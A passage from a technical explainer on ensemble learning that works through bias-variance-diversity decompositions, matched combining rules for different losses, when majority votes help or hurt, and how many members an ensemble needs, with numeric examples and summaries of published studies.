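Among symmetric losses, this leaves only the squared distance, again up to a change of variables. The absolute error is symmetric but is not a squared distance, so it has no exact identity. For example, two members predict 8 and 12, and we want an ensemble prediction whose gain is the same for every true value. The members' average absolute error is 5 whether the truth is 5 or 15. A prediction of 10 has a gain of 0 in both cases. Any other prediction between 8 and 12 has a gain in one case and an equal loss in the other, so 10 is the only candidate. But if the truth is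 10, the members' average error is 2 and the ensemble's is 0, a gain of 2, so no prediction has a constant gain.

Absolute error is convex, so the absolute error of the members' mean prediction is never larger than the members' average absolute error. Averaging gives no gain when the truth lies outside the range of the predictions, because all the members then err in the same direction.

The median minimises the average absolute distance to the members' predictions, so it is the centroid for absolute loss under Wood and colleagues' definition. But it can do worse than the average member. When members predict 8, 8 and 14 and the truth is 14, their average absolute error is 4, the mean's error is 4 and the median's is 6. Minimising the average distance to the members guarantees that the ensemble does no worse than its average member only if the loss is a Bregman divergence.

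Heskes also lists the error rate among the losses that the theorem rules out, but the 0/1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and so doesn't satisfy the theorem's continuity condition. Wood and colleagues prove separately that under the 0/1 loss no combining rule makes the gain over the average member independent of the label, and a majority vote can do worse than the average member.

Error rates therefore don't split cleanly into bias and variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which studies how the errors of AI models divide into the two parts, uses an older formula that multiplies the variance by +1 or −1 depending on the question, so averaging bias and variance separately over a dataset and adding them doesn't give the average error. The paper reports both quantities for the 0/1 loss but doesn't use them to compute its main measure, the share of error due to variance.

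Two further limits follow from Heskes's analysis. Bregman divergences are convex in the label, so they penalise a far-off label heavily. People often choose a loss such as absolute error to stop a few extreme cases from dominating the result, but Heskes suggests that no such robust loss has a clean decomposition. Belonging to the extended family is also not always enough. The α-divergences, which lie between the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its reverse, have a clean decomposition for unrestricted positive numbers but lose it when the numbers must sum to one.

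The reverse divergence has an exact decomposition when the combining rule is the plain mean of the probabilities. But it is useless for scoring forecasts against outcomes, because it is infinite whenever a prediction gives any probability to a class that did not occur.

Many models forecast a number as a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance, and are scored by the negative log of its density at the outcome. This score violates Heskes's conditions because it can be negative and because the prediction is two numbers while the label is one. The identity still holds for each outcome if the ensemble takes the geometric mean of the members' densities and rescales it to integrate to one.

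Under log loss, the matching rule for normal distributions averages the members' precisions (one divided by the variance) and weights each member's mean by its precision. Suppose one model forecasts tomorrow's temperature with mean 10 and variance 1, and another with mean 14 and variance 4. The combined forecast has mean 10.8 and variance 1.6. Its log loss is 0.91 below the members' average, whatever the temperature turns out to be.

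### Which average predicts better

An exact identity makes analysis easier, but it is not evidence that the combining rule matched to the loss gives better predictions. Wood and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that the centroid combiner is superior. They cite older experiments in which the product rule did better or worse than the mean depending on the circumstances.

For log loss, neither rule is always better. Both produce probabilities that sum to one, so if they differ, the mean gives more probability to some class and the product rule gives more to another. Which rule has the lower loss depends on which class occurs. In the example with 0.70 and 0.97, averaging log-odds has the lower expected loss if such events happen more than about 87% of the time, and averaging probabilities does if they happen less often.

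When all the members lean the same way on a yes-or-no question, averaging their log-odds gives a probability further from one half than averaging their probabilities. This helps if the members are too cautious, for instance because each has seen only part of the evidence, but hurts if they are overconfident. An extreme member also has much more influence on the log-odds. If the second member gives 0.9999 instead of 0.97, the log-odds rule moves from 0.897 to 0.993, while the mean only moves from 0.835 to 0.850. If the event then doesn't happen, the log-odds rule has a loss of 5.04 and the mean has a loss of 1.90. The identity still holds, since the average member's loss is 5.21, but the log-odds rule improves on that only slightly. The effect is even worse if a member gives a class a probability of exactly zero, because the product rule then gives that class zero probability however confident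 the others are.

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that, for members that differ only by chance, averaging log probabilities reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, just as averaging predictions does under squared error. Averaging probabilities also reduces the variance, but it can raise or lower the bias.

Adlam and colleagues give an example in which averaging probabilities changes the bias. Half of all training runs produce a model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.8, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.6. The central prediction is 0.710 for a single model and 0.705 for an ensemble that averages the probabilities of two such models. The bias therefore rises slightly if class 1 is correct and falls slightly if class 2 is. Even when the bias rises, the Jensen guarantee ensures that the total loss of the averaged probabilities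 is no higher than the average member's. Wood and colleagues conclude that the fall in variance always more than makes up for the rise in bias.

Gupta and colleagues found that averaging probabilities reduced the bias in their experiments. They suggest that this unexpected reduction partly explains why ensembles of classifiers work so well.

Averaging log probabilities cannot reduce the bias when the members differ only by chance. Averaging probabilities is not necessarily better, though, because the total loss also depends on how much each rule reduces the variance. Both rules need only the members' saved predictions, so a developer can score each rule on held-out data with very little computation.

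## Majority votes, where diversity can raise the error

One of the most common ensembles takes a majority vote among classifiers and is measured by its error rate. The guarantees for squared error and log loss don't apply here. Disagreement between the classifiers can lower or raise the error rate, depending on which examples they disagree on.

### The gain depends on the true label

Wood and colleagues prove in their Theorem 10 that, under the 0/1 loss, no combining rule makes an ensemble's gain (its members' average error minus its own error) independent of the label. The proof needs only one input on which the members disagree. Suppose 60% of the members answer class 1 and 40% answer class 2. The ensemble has to output a single label, and the table shows its gain.

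| Ensemble's answer | Gain if class 1 is right | Gain if class 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| Class 2 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |

An exact identity would need the same number twice in one of the rows. With more than two classes, the ensemble could also pick a class that no member chose. Its gain would then be 1 if that class is right and −0.6 if class 1 is right, so the gain would still depend on which class is right.

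Under the usual definition, diversity here is the average 0/1 loss between the majority's answer and the members' answers, which is 0.4 whichever class is right. The vote's loss is 0.4 below the members' average loss if the majority is right and 0.4 above it if the majority is wrong.

For losses without an identity, Wood and colleagues define the diversity-effect as the average member risk minus the ensemble risk. The ensemble risk then equals the average member risk minus the diversity-effect for any loss, but this is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. The diversity-effect is negative whenever the ensemble does worse than its average member, and computing it requires labels.

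The decomposition can still show where an ensemble's error comes from. Wood and colleagues compared bagged trees with random forests on the MNIST handwritten digits, splitting each error rate into the effects of bias, variance and diversity. Random forests did worse than bagged ensembles of the same size when both were small, but better when both were larger. The individual trees in the forests had a much larger variance effect, and the diversity effect grew with the number of trees until it outweighed the extra variance.

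### Good and bad diversity

*“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* (Brown and Kuncheva, 2010) shows exactly when diversity helps a two-class majority vote. With two classes, members who disagree with the vote must be wrong when the vote is correct and right when it is wrong. Suppose the number of members is odd, so that there are no ties, and let d be the share of members who disagree with the vote on a given input.

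- If the vote is right, the members' average error is d and the vote's error is 0, so the vote's error is the average error minus d.
- If the vote is wrong, the members' average error is 1 − d and the vote's error is 1, so the vote's error is the average error plus d.

Averaging over all inputs gives

vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the sum of the disagreement on inputs where the vote is right, divided by the total number of inputs. Bad diversity is the sum on inputs where the vote is wrong, divided by the same number.

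An example with three voters and six yes-or-no questions shows how much this matters. The table gives the number of voters who get each question wrong.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Case B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In case A, only one voter is right on each of questions 4 to 6, and it is a different voter each time. In case B, only one voter is wrong on each of questions 3 to 5, again a different voter each time. In both cases, the voters split two to one on three questions and each voter gets two questions wrong, so the average error is 1/3.

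In case A, the vote is wrong on all three split questions. These are half of the questions, and one voter in three disagrees with the vote on each, so the bad diversity is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and the vote's error is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. In case B, the vote is right on all three split questions, so the good diversity is 1/6 and the vote's error is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

In both A and B, any two voters are both right on three questions, both wrong on one, and split on the other two. Every statistic that depends only on pairs of voters is therefore the same in A and B, although the vote makes three times as many errors in A.

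Brown and Kuncheva describe the difference in terms of wasted votes. In case A, the one correct vote on each of questions 4 to 6 is wasted because it doesn't change the outcome. The majority vote's error is lowest when the correct answer wins by a single vote wherever it wins and every voter is wrong on the remaining questions. The error is highest when the correct answer loses by a single vote wherever it loses and every voter is right on the remaining questions. For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the error is 0.1 in the best arrangement and 0.6 in the worst.

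In the worst arrangement of m voters' errors, the majority vote's error is 2m/(m + 1) times the average error, as long as the result is at most 1. For three voters this factor is 1.5, so case A is the worst possible for an average error of 1/3. Case B is not the best possible, because if each of the six questions had exactly one wrong voter, the average error would still be 1/3 and the vote would never be wrong.

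Brown and Kuncheva drew ensembles at random from 2,000 linear classifiers, each only slightly better than chance at a two-class checkerboard problem. Some ensembles of three did far better than their average member and others far worse, while ensembles of 1,001 were all much alike in how they compared with their average member. When they drew instead from a pool selected for accuracy, voting improved less on the average member, but the final error was lower.

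Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a similar result for single models, whose answers to a two-class question vary between training runs. This variance adds to the expected error when most runs give the right answer, but reduces it when most give the wrong answer, because a run that departs from the usual answer is then right. Voting removes variance in both cases. If 60% of training runs get a question wrong, a single model has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote among a thousand such models is almost certain to be wrong.

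With more than two classes, a member who disagrees with a wrong ensemble vote may also be wrong, so only the members who are right count toward bad diversity.

### Independent voters

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If three voters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where the first term covers all three being right and the second covers exactly two. For p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the majority is right more often than a single voter. For p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority is right less often.

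A majority vote is therefore more accurate than its individual voters when they are usually right and less accurate when they are usually wrong, a caution that Riddle (1999) includes in lecture notes on ensembles. Adding voters strengthens both effects. Five voters who are each right with probability 0.6 reach a majority accuracy of 0.683, which tends to 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority's accuracy tends to 0.

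Both groups of three are equally diverse, because two voters in the same group disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. When each voter is right with probability 0.6, the good diversity is 0.144 and the bad diversity is 0.096. These values are swapped when that probability is 0.4.

Real classifiers rarely err independently, since they often learn from the same data. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out how much this costs in a simple model. Each voter errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two voters have correlation ρ. If each voter is right with probability α, which is above one half, the error of the vote never falls below

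Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

however many voters there are. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, this floor is 0.21. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.36, so an unlimited number of these voters would do slightly worse than three independent ones, whose error is 0.352. The floor reaches zero only when the correlation does.

### A condition under which voting cannot hurt

Without any assumptions, a majority vote's error can be up to twice the average member's. The vote is wrong on a question only if at least half of the members are wrong on it, so the average error is at least half the vote's error. Even accurate members can come close to this limit. For example, if 50 of 101 classifiers never err and the other 51 all make the same mistakes on 10% of the questions, the average error is about 5% and the vote's error is 10%.

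Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, call such ensembles pathological and introduce a condition, competence, that excludes them. Let W be the share of members who are wrong on a given input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

For example, if t = 0.4, inputs that 40% to 50% of the members get wrong must be at least as common as inputs that 50% to 60% get wrong.

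Case A isn't competent, because at t = 1/3 no question has a W between 1/3 and 1/2, but half of the questions have a W of 2/3. Case B is competent. At t = 1/3, half of its questions have a W of 1/3 and none has a W of 2/3. At t = 0 the condition also holds, because most voters got five questions right and only one question wrong.

Theisen and colleagues prove that the majority vote of a competent ensemble never has a higher error than the average member. With two classes, if a share W of the members is wrong, then a share W disagrees with a correct vote and a share 1 − W disagrees with a wrong one. Competence requires disagreeing minorities of any given size or larger to be at least as common when the vote is correct as when it is wrong, so good diversity is at least as large as bad diversity. With more classes, the most common answer can be right even when most members are wrong, which only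 helps the vote.

Competence is sufficient but not necessary for a majority vote to help. Suppose three voters face ten questions. All three are wrong on six questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the other four. The condition fails at t = 0, since a majority is right on only four of the ten questions. The vote still helps, because its error is 0.6 and the average error is 0.73. A group can easily fail the condition this way when the questions are very hard. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), which builds on the theorem, also gives simple cases that aren't competent.

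### Disagreement relative to error

Competence guarantees that voting does no harm, but not that it is worth the cost of training more models. For this, Theisen and colleagues compare two ratios. The ensemble improvement rate is the share of the average member's error that the vote removes:

improvement rate = (average member error − vote error) / average member error

The disagreement-error ratio is the disagreement rate divided by the average member error. Here the disagreement rate is the probability that two members drawn at random with replacement give different labels. On a question that splits three voters two to one, this probability is 4/9. In both case A and case B, half of the questions are split this way, so the disagreement rate is 2/9.

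| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Disagreement-error ratio | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Vote error | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Improvement rate | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Competent | No | Yes |

For a competent ensemble and K classes, Theisen and colleagues prove that

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K

The upper bound holds even without competence. A vote can correct a member only on inputs where that member's answer differs from the vote's. Because the vote is the most common answer, a random member differs from it no more often than from another random member. Voting therefore can't reduce the error rate by more than the disagreement rate.

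This is useful in practice because measuring disagreement does not require labels. Suppose a team has trained two networks in the same way, each with an error rate of about 8%, and they disagree on 4% of inputs. The ratio of disagreement to error is about 0.5, so a vote among any number of such networks would still have an error rate of about 4% or more. If that is not good enough, the team can skip training the others.

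The lower bound does need competence. With two classes, two members disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The average member error therefore equals the probability that two random members are both wrong, plus half the disagreement rate. For competent ensembles, Theisen and colleagues show that the vote's error is at most twice the probability that both are wrong. Substituting one into the other gives

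vote error ≤ 2 × average member error − disagreement rate

which means that the improvement rate is at least the ratio minus 1.

For case B, the lower bound only guarantees an improvement rate of at least −1/3. Competence gives a stronger guarantee, that the rate is at least 0. The true rate, 1/2, lies between 0 and the upper bound of 2/3. Case A violates both guarantees, with an improvement rate of −1/2. The lower bound guarantees an improvement only if the ratio is above 1 for two classes, or above 1.44 for ten. If the ratio is below that threshold but not close to 0, a competent ensemble may improve a lot or not at all.

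### Experiments with trees and neural networks

Theisen and colleagues tested the condition and the bounds on random forests and bagged random-feature classifiers (linear models on top of random transformations of the input), which they trained on MNIST and two datasets with two classes each, Thyroid (medical) and QSAR (chemical). Their deep ensembles were groups of five ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and groups of 25 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned for seven language tasks. They also used two sets of 100 networks that other researchers had sampled by Bayesian methods.

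Competence held in almost every case, including for the ResNet18 networks on corrupted photographs. It failed slightly for BERT on two of the seven tasks, MRPC and SST-2, and Theisen and colleagues suggest that noise from small test sets could explain this.

They then varied the size of the models and compared the improvement rate with the disagreement-error ratio. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the two Thyroid settings. Some of this correlation may be automatic, since both ratios have the average member error in the denominator. The fitted lines also often differed from the line in the lower bound, and random forests and random-feature classifiers gave different lines on the same data. So the disagreement-error ratio is a good guide to which models in one family will gain more from voting, but predicting how much an ensemble will gain requires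 measurements on that family.

The gains were much weaker for models that fit their training data perfectly. For the random-feature classifiers, both ratios peaked at the size where a model could just reach zero training error, then fell as the models grew, and the largest had a disagreement-error ratio below 1. The ResNet18 networks behaved similarly when Theisen and colleagues varied their width and batch size. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks with no training errors. The BERT models, which are very large relative to their training sets, had ratios below 1 and low improvement rates on all seven tasks.

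Random forests are an exception. Their gains rose until the trees fitted the training data and then stayed constant, because a tree stops splitting once it makes no training errors. The Bayesian networks, which don't fit their training data perfectly, had ratios above 1 and large gains. The result for deep ensembles is more worrying because large networks often do fit their training data perfectly. A vote among five of them takes five times as much compute as running one and may remove only a small part of the error.

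### Whether diversity measures predict the vote

Before this work, researchers had proposed many measures of diversity, hoping to use them to choose good ensembles. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested ten of these in four experiments. All ten use only a record of which members were right on which items. Six are computed over the whole group, and four compare members in pairs. One of the four, the double-fault measure, is the share of items that both members get wrong.

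Their simulation generated artificial votes for three, five or nine classifiers of equal accuracy, with the same degree of dependence between every pair. Every measure predicted the vote's improvement over the best member very well, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly.

This relied on every pair of classifiers being equally dependent. Kuncheva and Whitaker next listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 items. The correlation between diversity and the vote's accuracy fell to about 0.52 for nine of the measures. In one of the 563 patterns, the classifiers' errors were negatively correlated, which most people would count as high diversity, but the vote got 17 items right, one fewer than each classifier alone.

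The remaining measure, coincident failure diversity, had a correlation of 0.74. Cases A and B suggest why it did better. The other nine measures have identical values in the two cases, but coincident failure diversity is 0.5 in case A and 0.75 in case B. It is calculated only from the items that at least one member gets wrong, and each item is scored by how few members fail on it, from 1 if only one does to 0 if all do.

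On real data the relationship was much weaker. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers to recognise malignant breast tumours, giving each member different features of the same 569 cases. The correlations between the diversity measures and the vote's improvement over the best member were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value. Their last experiment used nine classifiers on two other datasets, and the average correlation between diversity and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the dataset and how they built the ensemble.

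The double-fault measure was sometimes an exception, with a correlation of −0.95 for bagged neural networks on one dataset. But it counts errors directly, so it partly measures the members' accuracy. In an earlier related study, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only double fault and a measure of item difficulty had a reasonable correlation with majority votes. They found this unsurprising because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

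Kuncheva and Whitaker conclude that wanting diverse classifiers makes sense, but that measuring diversity usefully remained an unsolved problem. They warn that their real ensembles improved little on the best member, which left little for the measures to predict, and that methods such as boosting might produce a wider range. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* later disputed the finding that there is no clear link between diversity and accuracy, based on extensive experiments with several common measures.

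The strong correlations that Theisen and colleagues found are consistent with the weak ones for the breast-cancer teams. Theisen and colleagues varied the size of the models, which changed the gains a great deal, and compared the vote with the average member. The breast-cancer teams were all much alike, and the comparison was with the best member. Dividing the disagreement by the error also matters, because a 5% disagreement rate is large for members with 4% error but small for members with 40% error.

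Selecting for diversity can still help when the candidates are equally good. Tieman and Markou found that their most diverse groups of language models gave fewer wrong majority answers than groups of matched ability on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the diverse groups failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100, so they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100.

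## Measuring bias, variance and diversity, and choosing the number of members

One trained ensemble and a labelled test set are enough to measure how much the ensemble improves on its average member. Splitting the members' error into bias and variance takes far more computation, because it requires training the whole ensemble many times.

### Measuring one trained ensemble

To measure the gain, a developer saves every member's prediction on every test case and computes the average member loss, ensemble loss and diversity. If the combining rule matches the loss, the diversity on each case equals the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. A discrepancy larger than rounding error therefore means the code has a mistake, such as a mismatched combining rule, a divergence with its arguments swapped, or a variance function that divides by m − 1 instead of m.

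Under a matched rule, diversity doesn't depend on labels, so the developer can estimate it on far more inputs than the test set contains. If diversity has a standard deviation of 5 across inputs, the standard error of its mean is 0.25 with 400 labelled cases and 0.025 with 40,000 unlabelled inputs. Estimating the losses still requires labels, as does estimating the gain from averaging probabilities under log loss.

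These numbers describe one particular set of members. If two ways of building an ensemble give diversities of 2.4 and 2.6, the difference may come from the random starts. The developer would have to train several ensembles each way to find out.

### The decomposition over training runs

Wood and colleagues derive their main result, Theorem 5, by averaging the identity over training runs. For any given set of members,

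ensemble risk = average member risk − diversity

Now let everything random about training vary: the training cases, the bootstrap samples, the initial weights. The left side becomes the ensemble's expected risk. On the right, the average member risk becomes the mean of the members' own expected risks, and each of these splits into noise, bias and variance, as it does for any single model under a Bregman loss. The noise is the same for every member. Substituting gives

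expected ensemble risk = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Here diversity means the average over training runs, and Wood and colleagues call its value for a single ensemble the "ambiguity". A member's centre is the prediction with the smallest expected loss to the member's predictions across runs. The member's bias is the loss between the best possible prediction and this centre, and its variance is the expected loss between the centre and the member's predictions.

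The theorem doesn't require the members to be independent. The bias and variance terms each concern one member at a time, so any dependence between members, whether from shared data or from sequential training as in boosting, affects the risk only through the diversity.

### Estimating the three terms

Nobody can draw fresh training sets from the source at will, so Wood and colleagues imitate this by subsampling the one they have:

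1. Draw 90% of the training cases at random, without replacement.
2. For each member, draw a bootstrap sample from that 90% and train the member on it.
3. Record every member's prediction on every test case.
4. Repeat for many trials. Their neural-network experiments used 100.

The centroid combiner estimates each member's centre from that member's predictions across the trials. It also computes the ensemble's prediction in each trial from all the members' predictions in that trial. The average bias is the mean loss between the labels and the members' centres. The average variance is the mean loss between each member's centre and that member's predictions. The diversity is the mean loss between the ensemble's prediction and its members' predictions in the same trial.

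The table shows the calculation for squared error, with two members, three trials and a single test case whose true value is 10.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Ensemble | Ensemble loss | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Trial 2 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Trial 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 12 | 11 | 1.67 | 3 |

The members' centres are 10 and 12, so their biases are 0 and 4 and the average bias is 2. Each member's predictions have a variance of 2.67 around its own centre. The decomposition gives 2 + 2.67 − 3 = 1.67, which is the ensemble's average loss.

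The three estimates add up exactly even with very few trials, because the identity applies to a set of trials just as it does to a set of members. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that there were enough trials. With t trials and squared error, the estimated variance is too low by 1/t of the true variance on average, and the estimated bias is too high by the same amount. This error is a third of the variance with three trials and 1% with 100.

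Two other errors don't shrink with more trials. Wood and colleagues compare the centres with the observed labels, since the best possible predictions are unknown, so their bias estimate includes the noise. Any two trials also share about 90% of their cases, so the predictions vary less than they would over fresh training sets. The effect of having collected this particular dataset therefore counts as bias, although in the theorem it is part of the variance.

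The number of models to train is the number of trials times the number of members, so 100 trials with 30 members require 3,000 models. Wood and colleagues make each ensemble of m + 1 members by adding one to the ensemble of m, so the same 3,000 models cover every size from 1 to 30. Building each size from scratch would take 46,500. Training 3,000 models is easy with decision trees and small networks but impractical with large language models.

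### The ceiling on diversity, and disparity

In a homogeneous ensemble, the expected diversity cannot exceed the average variance. The members share one centre, and the variance is their expected loss from it. Diversity is their average loss from the ensemble's prediction, which is defined as the point that minimizes this average. In every run, the diversity is therefore at most the members' average loss from the shared centre, and the expected value of that loss is the variance.

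Subtracting diversity can therefore at most cancel the variance, so the expected risk of a homogeneous ensemble never falls below noise plus bias. If every copy of a network underestimates the price of large houses, averaging a thousand copies gives the same underestimate with less scatter.

Members from different families can have different centres. Wood and colleagues call the average loss between the ensemble's own centre and the members' centres the "disparity", written Δ, and prove that

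ensemble bias = average bias − Δ

ensemble variance = average variance − diversity + Δ

Suppose the truth is 10 and two unrelated kinds of model predict 8 and 14 on average, each with a variance of 4. Their squared biases are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble predicts 11 on average, so its squared bias is 1 and Δ is 10 − 1 = 9. The diversity is 11, far above the average variance, and the ensemble's variance is 4 − 11 + 9 = 2. The ensemble's risk is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 10 + 4 = 14 for the average member.

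The reduction is large because one model errs low and the other high. If their averages were 12 and 14, the biases would still be 4 and 16, but the ensemble's centre would be 13 and its bias 9, which is only slightly below the members' average bias of 10 and worse than the better model's 4.

In the three-trial example, the two estimated centres differ and the estimated Δ is 1. If the two members were bagged trees of the same kind, the true Δ would be zero, and the difference would be due to chance with so few trials.

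### Covariance and correlation

An older formula for squared error, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, puts the dependence between members into a covariance. For members with the same distribution, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives the ensemble's variance as

variance/m + (1 − 1/m) × covariance

Ueda and Nakano add this to the noise and the bias of the ensemble, whereas Wood and colleagues start from the average bias of the members. The two biases differ by the disparity, so they are equal for a homogeneous ensemble. The covariance formula relies on the rule for the variance of a weighted sum, so it doesn't apply to the product rule or other non-linear combiners. Unlike diversity, covariance can also be negative.

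Covariance is defined between two members at a time, which may have inspired the many pairwise diversity measures. Under squared error, diversity is also an average over pairs. Wood and colleagues conjecture that diversity has no pairwise formula for Bregman losses in general, which would limit how much any pairwise measure could explain.

For a homogeneous ensemble under squared error, one can write diversity in terms of three numbers: the number of members m, the variance v of each, and the correlation r between any two. Diversity is half the expected squared difference between two members drawn at random with replacement. The draws pick two different members with probability 1 − 1/m, and the expected squared difference between these is 2v − 2rv. Otherwise the difference is zero. So

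diversity = (1 − 1/m)(1 − r)v

Subtracting this from v gives the ensemble's variance:

ensemble variance = rv + (1 − r)v/m

The table shows both for v = 4 and r = 0.25.

| Members | Diversity | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 1 |

Adding a second member gives half the improvement that an unlimited ensemble could achieve, whatever v and r are. Going from 20 members to infinitely many gives only a twentieth of it. Adding members cannot reduce the variance below rv, so the limit depends on the correlation r.

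When copies of a network are trained on the same data from different random starts, they are independent given the data, so the correlation r is the share of the variance that comes from the data they have in common. From one trained ensemble, we can estimate how much the predictions vary with the random start, but not how far all the members would have moved together with another training set. Measuring that takes new training sets, or at least the subsampling procedure.

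### Experiments with trees and networks

Wood and colleagues first tried the procedure on regression trees that predict California house prices. As they bagged more trees of depth 8, the average bias and average variance stayed constant because every tree was built the same way. Diversity increased, and this accounted for the entire fall in risk.

They then compared a single tree with three ensembles of 30 trees each.

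| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single tree, depth 8 | 0.47 |
| Bagged trees, depth 8 | 0.35 |
| Bagged trees, unlimited depth | 0.30 |
| Random forest | 0.28 |

The average variance is lowest for the shallow trees, higher for deep ones and highest for the forest's randomised trees. Variance adds to the risk of a single tree, but in an ensemble, higher variance also raises the maximum possible diversity. In large ensembles of trees with unlimited depth, diversity cancelled nearly all the variance, and the remaining risk was almost entirely the average bias of about 0.28.

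Such a complete cancellation implies that the trees are almost uncorrelated. This is probably partly due to the 90% subsampling, because the trials have most of their cases in common and so the trees in one ensemble share little variation. Over fresh training sets the correlation would be higher, and some of that 0.28 would count as variance.

On the MNIST digits, Wood and colleagues measured diversity with cross-entropy and compared it with the gap between the average tree's error rate and the ensemble's. With 20 trees, the gap was about 14.5 percentage points for a random forest and 9 for bagging. They attributed the larger gap entirely to the extra diversity from random feature choices. But the forest's individual trees also have higher variance, so the forest had more error to remove, and the difference in gaps is a poor measure of how much better the forest was than bagging.

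In bagging experiments on MNIST, neural networks with 20 hidden units had much higher diversity than networks with 100. The ensemble of larger networks still had lower cross-entropy, because its members had much lower bias and variance. The lower variance contradicts the traditional expectation that larger models have higher variance, but it agrees with other recent work on neural networks.

Boosting doesn't fit the pattern of constant bias and variance. Wood and colleagues boosted decision stumps (trees with a single question) on a synthetic dataset and found that the average bias and variance effects on the error rate changed as the ensemble grew. This happens because each new stump specialises in different cases from the earlier ones.

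Their experiments also help explain why the literature disagrees about whether diversity predicts accuracy. When they varied only the number of members, the squared correlation r² between diversity and the reduction in error was above 0.99 for trees and for networks of both sizes. This is nearly inevitable because diversity is the only term of the cross-entropy that the number of members affects. When they kept ten bagged trees and varied their depth instead, r² fell to 0.59, because depth also changes the trees' bias and variance. If all the points in a scatter plot come from one recipe with different numbers of members, a correlation between diversity and accuracy is therefore weak evidence for choosing more diverse members.

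### When another member helps

The correlation formula covers only squared error. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that for any convex loss, adding a member never raises the expected loss if the ensemble averages its members' predictions and the members are exchangeable. Members are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Random forests and deep ensembles have exchangeable members.

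The proof uses the fact that averaging the K members' predictions gives the same result as averaging the predictions of the K smaller ensembles formed by leaving out each member in turn. Because the loss is convex, the full ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of these smaller ensembles. If the members are exchangeable, the smaller ensembles all have the same expected loss, so the full ensemble's expected loss is no higher than theirs. Marshall and Proschan had proved the result in 1965, in a different context.

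In the earlier example, the members predict 8, 11 and 14 and the truth is 10. The three possible pairs have means of 9.5, 11 and 12.5 and losses of 0.25, 1 and 6.25, which average 2.5. All three members together have a loss of 1. One pair beats the full ensemble, but a developer who can't tell which pair it is does better on average by keeping all three members.

Fixed models of unequal quality become exchangeable when added in random order, so by the theorem, adding one at random helps on average. The theorem does not justify adding a model already known to be poor. If one model is always right and another is always off by 10, averaging them raises the loss from 0 to 25. Mattei and Garreau advise a weighted average when some models are known to be much better, and also for boosting, where the order of training matters.

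Exchangeability can also fail because one member is a copy. Suppose two independent members without bias each have a variance of 4, so their mean has a variance of 2. Adding a duplicate of the first member raises that member's total weight to two thirds and the variance of the mean to 2.22. Adding several lightly modified versions of one model to an ensemble would have a similar, though less exact, effect.

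For losses that curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, Mattei and Garreau also give a minimum size for the gain. For squared error, going from K − 1 to K members lowers the expected loss by at least

(1 − r)v / (K(K − 1))

This agrees exactly with the correlation formula. In the example with v = 4 and r = 0.25, the fifth member lowers the loss by 0.15 and the twentieth by 0.008.

Their theorem concerns plain averages, so it doesn't directly cover the other centroid combiners. *Expected loss of quasi-arithmetic means of exchangeable random variables* (Barczy and Páles, 2026) extends it to rules that transform each prediction, average the results and transform back, as the geometric and harmonic means do. For these rules, the expected loss never rises as members are added if the loss is convex as a function of the transformed prediction.

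Every Bregman loss for a single number meets this condition when the ensemble uses the matching rule. The transformed prediction is then φ′(q), and the derivative of the loss with respect to φ′(q) is q − y. This derivative increases with φ′(q), so the loss is convex in φ′(q). Examples include averaging log-odds under log loss and taking the harmonic mean under the Itakura–Saito loss.

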